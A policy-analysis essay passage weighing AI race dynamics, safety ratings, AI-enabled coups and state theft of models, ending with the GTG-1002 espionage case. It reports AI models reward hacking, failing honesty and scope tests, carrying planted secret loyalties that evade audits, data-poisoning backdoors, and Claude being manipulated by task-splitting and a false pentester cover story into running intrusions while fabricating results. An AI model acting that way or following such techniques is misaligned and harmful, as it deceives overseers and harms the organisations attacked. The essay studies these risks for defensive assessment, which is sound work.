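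The pauses in training are harder to reconcile with a race between companies. Miranda (2026) reported in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* that in August OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after it found security risks in its next model, Astra. On 1 September the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI accepted that such a model needed stronger safeguards.

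Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). OpenAI paused training again in September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by 17 November the company had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access.

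Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have held back some of their work. In April Anthropic limited Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to a handful of trusted organisations. On 31 August it announced that it had paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated tasks on which its models practise) for several weeks. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

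A race model allows for some precautions, especially by companies that are far ahead, so a pause alone does not refute it. But it predicts few precautions in a close contest, and OpenAI was in one. According to Zvi, the AI model OpenAI released in November only matched Anthropic's best on one general capability index and trailed it slightly on another. OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished product therefore counts against the race model.

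How strongly the cancellation counts depends on how much OpenAI lost from the delay and why it accepted that loss. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about seven weeks after the cancellation. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said the shelved model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at reporting on its own work. Those are safety failings, but business customers would also notice them within days, so OpenAI would have had reason to hold the model back even if it cared only about sales.

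The pauses also followed security incidents in which test versions of the companies' models had reached other organisations' systems. The 2013 model allows only two outcomes, success or disaster. Real companies also have smaller failures, which give them a selfish reason to be careful because they immediately bring lawsuits and bad publicity. The pauses are therefore good evidence that companies react to trouble they can see, but weaker evidence of how they would treat a danger that gives no warning, when all they notice beforehand is what they lose by waiting.

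Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better counterexample to the idea that companies always give way to competition, though it concerned the use of AI rather than the speed of development. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. No technical fault compelled the company to refuse, and it did so even though a rival could take the business.

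In early December, Zvi reported in *AI #197* that Anthropic had voluntarily acted on some of the measures Amodei wants in law, and that OpenAI was allowing some form of embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company). If Fudenberg and Koh are right, this should make restraint easier to sustain because it reduces what a company can hide, but it does not limit how fast either company develops its next model.

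The evidence supports a moderate version of the race model. Competition has weakened the promises companies make in advance, but it has not stopped them from interrupting work after something has gone wrong. An analyst should give companies some credit for these interruptions and very little for pledges they can rewrite.

### What safety ratings measure

Independent ratings are more systematic, and the most extensive is probably the Future of Life Institute's index. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies on the US school scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The last two columns of the table cover two of the six areas.

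| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

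"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its research on the problem, and its monitoring of models in internal use. It is the industry's weakest area and the one most closely related to AI takeover. Anthropic leads overall but has the same grade as OpenAI in this area.

The grades depend heavily on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that it has to take official claims as true. It could not assess, for example, how much companies spend on protecting model weights. It supplemented public documents with a survey, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that only five of the nine companies completed it. The four that did not, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral,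 are all in the bottom five. Their low grades may reflect indifference to safety or, in part, missing evidence.

Companies also get credit on some indicators for things other than safe practice. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. A company might reject that position and still run excellent tests. The experts could weigh the indicators in each area as they liked, and the institute kept their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much these indicators affected the results.

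Mistral objects that the framework does not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The French company releases open-weight models, so the objection is fair for indicators that assume the developer runs the model for its users. It doesn't excuse Mistral for not publishing a safety framework, which developers of open-weight models can write as easily as other developers.

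Gray Swan, a safety start-up, tests AI models rather than companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, and attacks on it succeeded in 2.3% of cases.

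Google thus has one of the worst results on one test and the best on another, though with different models. A company cannot easily explain away such scores, but they cover only how a finished model behaves in set situations. They would not show whether its developer had halved the testing period to meet a launch date. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, though it also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model had the worst result on prompt injection.

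Neither kind of rating shows which companies pose the largest threats, because neither measures what a company could do. Mistral has the lowest score in the index, but it is not a frontier company. A D+ for existential safety at Anthropic or OpenAI, with their vast computing power, is arguably more worrying than an F at Mistral. xAI has a failing grade and owns a lot of computing power, which makes it a stronger candidate for concern than its place behind the market leaders suggests. The index also predates the pauses of August and September, so some companies may score higher in the next edition.

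### Is a careful developer better than none?

Companies that warn about AI while building it commonly argue that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company takes part, so it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. Anthropic has made this argument most openly. They also say that a careful company can study the most capable models directly, show that safeguards are commercially workable, and speak to governments with authority, and that if it left, less careful companies would gain its customers and many of its staff.

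Gan's results support part of this. If rivals slow down only partly when one company holds back, a company that withdraws gives up its influence for a modest delay. In the 2013 model, an additional team makes everyone less safe in most cases, which supports the other side. Which effect is larger depends on how much the careful company speeds up the others.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that if the careful company stayed out, a careless one would win the race with a 30% risk of disaster. If the careful company joins, it has an even chance of winning and would run a risk of only 15%, but the competition also pushes the careless company to take more risk. If the careless company's risk rises to 40%, the average is 27.5% and joining has helped. If it rises to 50%, the average is 32.5% and joining has made things worse. The break-even point is 45%. Nobody has measured how much one company's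 presence raises the risks that others take, and people who accept the rest of the argument can still disagree about that number.

The most common objection is that every developer can say the same thing. If each of five companies believes it is the most careful, all five will stay in the race, and at least four of them will be wrong. They may all be sincere, because people who work at a company see its good intentions directly but see its rivals' intentions only through their products.

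The objection is strongest when the companies look alike from outside. The ratings do show differences, and it would be unfair to treat Anthropic's record as equivalent to xAI's. But the top two companies' ratings differ only slightly, and their grades for existential safety are the same. The revised pledges make the claim even harder to check. A promise to stop at a defined danger level, whatever rivals do, would set a careful company apart, because a careless one would not want to keep it. But any company could promise to stop only when it has a comfortable lead, since that would require almost nothing of it in a close race.

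An analyst can still test the claim by asking what a company has given up that its rivals did not. Anthropic's lost Pentagon contract is one example, and OpenAI's seven-week delay is a smaller one. The analyst can also check whether the company has said in advance what evidence would persuade it that its presence was making the race worse, because a company that can't name any is asking outsiders to trust its own assessment.

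## Assessing leaders and insiders who could seize power

The race models treat each company as one actor with one goal, so they leave out a chief executive who wants to rule a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest analysis of such executives and of presidents and generals with similar ambitions. An AI-enabled coup is a human takeover of a state in which AI systems replace the supporters a coup otherwise needs. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely people to stage one, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

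The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at work such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It applies to both democracies and dictatorships. It holds even if no one has solved alignment, because a leader could stage a coup with AI systems that only appeared loyal. Those systems might later take power from the leader, turning the human takeover into an AI takeover.

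### Why rulers need other people

Forethought starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, stall or warn someone. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) gives the example of Mamadou Dia, Senegal's prime minister, whose 1962 coup attempt failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

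A made-up example shows how strong this check can be. Suppose a plot needs 200 officers, each has a 98% chance of going along with it, and a single refusal would expose it. If the officers decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 1.8%. Raising each officer's chance to 99% increases that only to 13%, but if the plot needs just ten officers, the chance is 82% even at the original 98%. Real officers watch one another rather than deciding independently, so plotters try to give the impression that they have already won. Still, a plotter would gain far more from needing fewer people than from making each one slightly more willing.

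AI could reduce the number of people a leader needs after a coup as well as during it. Strikes and civil disobedience put pressure on a new ruler only while the ruler depends on the strikers' work. The ruler's human allies could lose influence in the same way once AI systems can do their jobs.

### An AI workforce that obeys one leader

The first of Forethought's three risk factors is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. This favours people who already have the authority to give orders. A head of state could demand obedient systems in the army and civil service, a senior commander could demand them in the armed forces, and a chief executive could demand them inside a company.

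Leaders and insiders would not need to be planning a coup when the AI systems that could enable one are built. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a military buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to follow his orders, and everyone is in a hurry. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In another scenario, engineers at an AI company want ethical limits on a system that will replace senior staff. Managers object that the limits would slow the work, so the system will do anything legal, including some things that could later make a coup possible.

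It is also hard to work out what a loyal but law-abiding system should do. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim that the other is acting illegally. If military robots follow the president, they may help him stage a coup, but a military will be reluctant to buy robots that decide for themselves which orders are lawful. If the robots instead deferred completely to a committee's interpretation of the law, the committee's members could use them to seize power.

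I find this the most convincing part of the argument because it requires so little ill will. Leaders generally like obedient staff, and many of the decisions that led to an obedient AI workforce would look like ordinary purchasing or management.

### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. Forethought considers the heads of AI projects the most worrying source of secret loyalties, because they have the most influence over how models are trained. A government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also instill one.

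Today it would be very hard to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without colleagues noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work. It would become easier if AI systems took over the research, because an executive could ask obedient systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could pass the loyalty on. By the time an army tested a model it wanted to buy, the systems that helped build it might already be compromised.

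A chief executive may be harder to guard against than an engineer with access to the code. Colleagues review the engineer's changes, but a chief executive may be able to replace the reviewers. Forethought therefore wants security measures that hold against a company's most senior people, who are usually the ones who can grant themselves exceptions.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find a secret loyalty they had planted in small models. Auditors who could only question the models from outside mostly missed it, while checks of the training data flagged signs of it. The loyalty was narrow and didn't always show itself in unfamiliar situations, so the result doesn't show how well a frontier developer could hide one. It does support Forethought's view that auditors need access to more than the finished model, though in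 a real case they might have to get that access from the person they were investigating.

### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable AI. Forethought expects it to develop in two ways. The number of frontier projects could fall because costs rise, because the leading project pulls further ahead once AI speeds up AI research, or because a government merges the projects into one. Within each project, security rules could restrict the strongest models to a few people, and automation could replace the researchers who now need to use them. Either development could benefit executives, as well as senior officials who demanded access on national security grounds.

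The number of leading developers has not clearly fallen since Forethought published its analysis. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard of a demanding science test, and the same three companies led in late 2026. China's open-weight models, which trail the leaders by some months, also limit how long any group could keep a capability to itself.

Restrictions on who can use a model are better documented. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, it let members of a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. In September, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full hacking abilities.

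Both restrictions had a defensive purpose, and Forethought itself recommends giving hacking capabilities first to those who secure critical systems. Access was also much less exclusive than in the situation Forethought fears. The companies announced what their models could do, people outside the companies could use them, and within five months of the Mythos restriction OpenAI had a model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Neither case is evidence that an executive wanted political power.

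The cases show how easily narrow access can arise for good reasons. Private companies decided who could use a capability that matters to national security, without an agreed public standard for choosing. The list of outside partners also doesn't cover everyone with access. Forethought notes that developers' employees can use versions with few safeguards, and that in 2025 no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. To assess the risk of a coup, an analyst would most need to know who inside the company could use the unrestricted model and whether anyone reviewed what they did with it.

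### How an advantage could become a seizure of power

The three risk factors can reinforce one another. Openly obedient systems inside a company could create secretly loyal ones for use elsewhere. Exclusive access to the best research systems could keep outsiders from detecting those loyalties. A secretly loyal system could also give the person it serves better help than it gives anyone else, and could mislead that person's opponents when they ask it for advice.

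Forethought illustrates this with the fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, who heads a US government project that combines all frontier AI development. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later he fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he has all future systems made secretly loyal to him in a way that no outside organisation can detect. When the president moves towards war, Reeves uses the army's robots to take over the government. He has authority over the project from the start, but turns to secret loyalties only after becoming convinced that other people can't be trusted with what he has built.

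Forethought sorts possible coups into two groups. In the first, the plotter uses military AI. A leader might command it openly because of a badly designed chain of command, control it through a secret loyalty, or hack it. A company or official might instead build a separate force in secret. All of these routes except the last require an army that has already automated much of its fighting. It wouldn't have to automate all of it, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because other forces stayed out.

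The second group consists of ordinary coups and democratic backsliding, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power step by step. AI could help with these even without robot soldiers. Governments have many legal powers they seldom use for lack of staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader apply them selectively against opponents. AI systems that follow the leader's orders could also replace officials who might have refused or reported those orders, including those in bodies meant to restrain the leader, such as electoral commissions.

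The second group favours heads of state far more than company executives. A head of state already has lawful authority over force and the people who command it, and only has to escape the limits on that authority. An executive who wants to rule first has to gain control of one or the other.

### What the history of coups can tell us

Powell and Thyne's dataset is a standard source on how often people try to seize power. It covers illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive, and counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The plotters who held Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed by this measure.

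| Region | Coup attempts, 1950–2010 | Share successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |
| World | 457 | 49.7% |

The number of coup attempts differs greatly between regions, but the success rate differs much less (Europe's is lower, but it comes from only twelve cases). This suggests that stable countries avoid coups mainly because few people try, rather than because most attempts fail. Consistent with this, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a statistical study of coups and other irregular changes of leader, finds that the expected chance of success strongly affects whether anyone makes an attempt. If AI improved the odds, there could be attempts in countries that have not had one for generations.

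Coups have also become less common. Powell and Thyne count twelve successful coups in 1963 and twelve in 1966, but only twelve from 2003 to 2010. They leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them as an excuse for repression. The success rate of about half therefore applies only to open attempts, and excludes, for example, a plot that collapsed because an officer refused to join.

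The regional figures are only a rough guide to which kinds of government are vulnerable. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds military regimes particularly vulnerable, while 80,000 Hours describes coups in mature democracies as almost unknown. Forethought explains this by soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers are loyal too. An analyst can rely on this low base rate as long as soldiers are human, but it would be a much weaker guide to a country with an automated army, where that explanation would no longer apply.

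The dataset also omits two of the people who matter most here. One is the sitting leader who seizes extra power. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such cases from their list of candidates because nobody was trying to unseat the leader. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) counts 147 power grabs by sitting leaders between 1950 and 2022, or about two a year. Its definition covers rapid and illegal moves by national leaders against the institutions that restrain them. Forethought fears that presidents and prime ministers would use AI to seize extra power, and these cases show that such leaders have long seized it without AI.

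Company executives are not part of the state, so Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup would exclude them even if they overthrew the government. Their absence from the data is therefore not evidence of restraint, and until now no executive has had an AI workforce or anything like it. Analysts have to judge executives mainly by their means and the checks on them, so estimates for executives are less certain than those for heads of state.

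### Does the leader's character matter?

Forethought treats opportunity as the main factor, since many people who would never plan a coup might attempt one if they found themselves in a position to succeed. *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, puts more weight on personality. It focuses on people who score high on traits such as narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and sadism, and attributes these traits to Hitler, Stalin and Mao. It argues that such people are especially drawn to power and often good at getting it, and that advanced technology could make the harm they do far greater and longer-lasting.

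The historical evidence linking leaders' personalities to the harm they do is suggestive but hard to use. Biographers describe the personalities of dictators after learning about their crimes, and a list of the worst rulers can't show how many leaders with similar traits did no comparable harm. It also gives no estimate for the people who now run governments or AI companies.

The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. A conventional dictator's cruelty meets some resistance from the people who have to carry it out and from allies who might remove him. If AI replaced those people, the outcome would depend much more on what the ruler wanted. Analysts can explain why a coup might happen without assuming a malevolent leader, but they would need to consider one when estimating how bad the consequences could be.

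### Gaining control without a coup

A coup gives someone control of one state, and no state today makes all the world's important decisions. 80,000 Hours points out that no country earns more than a quarter of global income and no company earns as much as 1%. Its analysis of extreme power concentration therefore covers more than coups. A small group could also become rich enough to influence institutions easily or bypass them, or it could benefit as most people lost the ability to understand what was happening and act together in their own interests.

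Each of these makes the others easier. Wealth buys political influence and control over information, and a public that can't see what is going on is less likely to object to a merger or a change in the law. Someone who has taken over an important institution can use it to gather more wealth. Elections might continue throughout, but if AI changed the economy very fast, a lot could happen between them. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which of these forces matters most.

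Some developments could make seizing power harder. Commercial competition could give ordinary customers better and better models, AI progress might not accelerate enough for anyone to gain a lasting lead, and new tools might make governments more transparent. In late 2026 there is more evidence that competition is having this effect than of a runaway lead, since several companies sell very capable models to anyone who can pay.

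An analyst who takes this route seriously has to look at what share of a government's revenue comes from a few AI companies, how many of its decisions rely on the same supplier's systems, and whether officials could still get advice from anyone else. Checking these signs would be more useful than looking for an illegal order or secret plan, because there may be none to find and the executives involved may have followed every law.

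### How far the checks would hold

Forethought acknowledges that the capabilities it describes were far beyond those of AI systems in April 2025. Hacking has advanced fastest since then, as Mythos and Astra show, but no country has a robot army that could occupy a capital without human soldiers. It is very uncertain when AI will have all these capabilities. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that AI could do every human task by 2047, but gave the same odds for the automation of every occupation only by 2116. Several heads of AI companies expect human-level AI within a few years.

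This is a good reason to think an AI-enabled military coup is unlikely in the next year or two, but a weaker reason to postpone the question, because some important decisions come early. A government that buys systems designed to obey its leader may find it hard to change them once the leader depends on them. Democratic backsliding with AI help also requires much less than an automated army.

Rival developers with similar systems could limit one another by inspecting each other's models or helping the government defend itself, and Forethought agrees that the risk is much higher when only one project is at the frontier. But rivals can respond only to capabilities they know about, and they are less of a check on a head of state, who may be able to choose between them. Competition can therefore make it easier for a government to get what it wants. After Anthropic's refusal, for example, the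 Pentagon could look for a more willing supplier.

Courts, legislatures and company boards are older checks, and their strength varies. A board that can dismiss a chief executive is a real obstacle if its members know what the company's internal models are doing. Goldsmith's 147 cases show that national leaders have repeatedly moved against the institutions meant to restrain them.

A leader could also remove the safeguards designed to stop him. Forethought accepts this but argues that safeguards would still help, for several reasons. A government can't rewrite a supplier's contract on its own, and other powerful people would lose by letting one leader escape scrutiny. Safeguards may also prevent opportunities from arising, which matters if most would-be coup leaders are opportunists. Few powerful people can be sure they would be the one to take control, so most have an interest in rules that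 bind everyone.

The last reason seems the weakest. It holds while power is fairly evenly spread, but a leader with a large advantage already knows who would probably win. The point about opportunists is stronger, though it gives little reassurance about the determined and manipulative people Althaus and Baumann describe. Safeguards against them would have to be controlled by people the leader could not dismiss.

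The focus on leaders also overlooks outside hackers. Once models as capable as Mythos become widely available, a small group with no official position could disrupt communications or government systems during a political crisis. Forethought does include foreign hackers among those who might plant a secret loyalty, and an outsider who stole an unrestricted model would gain some of an insider's means.

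Disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it. A hacker who shuts down a ministry has no authority over its staff or the army, and cannot replace them with AI without a huge amount of computing power. A president, a general or the head of a major developer starts with at least some of that authority or computing power. Outsiders are more likely to matter in a coup by helping someone who already holds such a position, or by creating an emergency that a leader can use to demand more power.

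## Assessing states and their armed forces

A state can cause a catastrophe through soldiers, spies and officials who believe they are protecting the country, without the personally loyal AI that a head of state would need to plot against the constitution. Abroad, it could race for military advantage, steal or sabotage a rival's AI, or use AI in war and weapons programmes. At home, it could use AI to repress its own people. Different states have the means for each of these actions, and different parts of a state would carry them out, so a single entry for "China" or "the United States" leaves out most of what an analyst needs to know.

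### Racing for military advantage

Governments can have more reason to race than companies. A company that loses a race may still be able to buy the winner's product, but a government may expect the winner to dictate terms to it. In the 2013 race model, that expectation corresponds to an enmity close to 1. Martin adds in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* that advanced AI could speed up weapons development and make the future look all-or-nothing, which would raise the stakes of any conflict between great powers. A government can also change the conditions of the race, for example by waiving a safety test or making a project secret.

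Only the United States and China have developers close enough to the frontier for this kind of race. The evidence that governments are running such a race is weaker than political speeches suggest, since private companies own most of the computing power and fund it by selling to ordinary customers. Governments are more visible as buyers. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute flagged the industry's turn to military uses as an emerging source of present harm. Anthropic's lost Pentagon contract shows that a government can penalize a company financially for keeping limits on military use, but not that the government wanted less safety testing.

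### Theft and sabotage

Stealing a model can make a disaster more likely by shrinking the leader's advantage. In the race model's earlier example, with an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.4 could maintain a safety level of 0.8. If theft cut that lead to 0.1 and the leader knew it, the leader could maintain a level of only 0.2, and the probability of disaster would rise from 20% to 80%. A thief can also remove a model's safeguards.

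States may want a developer's methods as much as its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen methods could therefore save a rival years of work. But using them requires chips, data and engineers, so China would gain far more from stealing them than a small state would, unless the small state resold them.

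A saboteur wants a rival's AI project to fail or misbehave. For instance, an attacker might plant harmful material in training data so that a model behaves normally until something triggers the harmful behaviour. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, argue that once AI can automate AI research, states will have strong incentives either to acquire it or to keep rivals from having it. States have sabotaged valuable programmes before. The Stuxnet malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Some strategists propose threatening sabotage to deter a rival from racing ahead.

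### RAND's five levels of attacker

The standard way to describe such attackers comes from the research organisation RAND. Its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, sorts operations to steal weights into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC) by the resources behind them.

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
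| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers choosing easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicates; insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
| OC4 | One hundred, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | One thousand, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

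The OC levels describe operations rather than actors, and a powerful state can run cheap operations as well as expensive ones. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers could each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. These states reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets, so a developer faces one only if a state considers its models important enough.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. The experts rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for attackers at each operational capacity (OC) level against a company with ordinary security. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the first three levels but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND then defined five security levels (SL) to match the attacker levels, so a company at SL3 could probably stop an OC3 operation but not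 an OC4 one.

The ratings are least certain for states, because the experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. Several experts who had worked in national security said that most of the advanced state attacks they know about never become public. Public figures do give some idea of the scale. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. RAND also warned that its analysis mostly assumed a foreign attacker. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights from the state where it is based, which can use legal powers and physical force.

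### How well developers could resist

Developers do not publish their security levels, as a speaker points out in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. Outsiders therefore have to estimate them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier developers at roughly security level 3 (SL3), which would leave them vulnerable to the ordinary operations of capable states.

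A breach that Anthropic discovered in April 2026 is consistent with that estimate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw to use models, including Mythos Preview, without permission for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights, and using a model through the company's servers is much easier than copying it, but a state willing to bribe or blackmail a contractor could have started with the same access.

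Thiergart and colleagues, who work with security staff from frontier developers, want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Their draft standard would disconnect the training network from the internet and keep the weights in enclosures with physical limits on how much data can leave, so an attacker who got inside would need a very long time to copy out a large model. The same limits might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which some developers might want to do.

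Money alone won't close the remaining security gaps quickly. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a model's protection in memory depends partly on the computer's main processor, so an attacker who controls that processor may get around that protection. Chip makers need years to change such designs. Nobody can reliably detect harmful material that a sophisticated attacker has hidden in training data. Private companies also cannot vet staff as thoroughly as an intelligence agency can.

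Methods are harder to protect than weights because an engineer can memorize a method and leave with it. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal something in conversation or at a conference. Limiting each researcher's knowledge to part of the method would help, though it would hinder the research somewhat. According to both RAND studies and the draft standard, companies are likely to need help from governments at the top two security levels.

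Companies' plans do not yet match that ambition. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its models against states, and judged that it was not on track to do so in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has argued since revising its policy in February 2026 that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. In an essay for IFP, a US think tank, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, has proposed a national sprint to reach SL5. Until something like it happens, an analyst should assume that a leading state would probably succeed if it made stealing a model a top priority. This judgement concerns states' capabilities and is not evidence that such a theft has taken place.

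### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case of a state apparently using AI against foreign targets is an espionage campaign. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations, and named the group GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks, a handful of them successful, on about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

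The attackers built a framework that split each intrusion into small tasks and passed them to many copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms testing a client's defences. Claude mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

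Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. They used mostly standard, free software.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a more modest picture in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said people had to build the framework, which was the hardest part. He thought a campaign like this would have taken a team of about ten without AI. A team that size matches RAND's OC3, the level of a crime syndicate, so the size of the operation alone is not evidence that a state was behind it.

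Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence" according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), but its published account contains no evidence for this. Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons:

- The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers.
- Its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security.
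- It mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

He said there was further evidence he could not disclose. China's Foreign Ministry replied that Anthropic was making accusations without evidence and that the Chinese government opposes hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

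Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Office hours and holidays are easy to imitate, and private contractors keep them too. Many buyers of stolen secrets would choose similar targets. An overlap with known infrastructure would be much better evidence, but outsiders have not seen it.

Security researchers raised the same problem about the whole campaign. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes the lack of "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that let other victims recognise the attacker. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, made the same complaint and said existing tools could already do what Anthropic described. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited the company for coming forward but said nobody outside the company knew how often people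 had to step in or which tasks AI sped up.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use a US company's model, with which they were likely to be caught, when they could use a Chinese one. She suggested they might have wanted Washington to notice. But the attackers may simply have wanted the best tool available, and there is no more public evidence for her theory than for the attribution to Chinese state hackers.

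Anthropic could see what its model did, so its account of the automation deserves more trust than its account of who was responsible. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders should adopt AI. The case is fair evidence that AI lets a few skilled people run a larger espionage campaign, and weaker evidence about China. It provides little evidence about whether any state would risk a catastrophe, because spying is routine and the group was after information.

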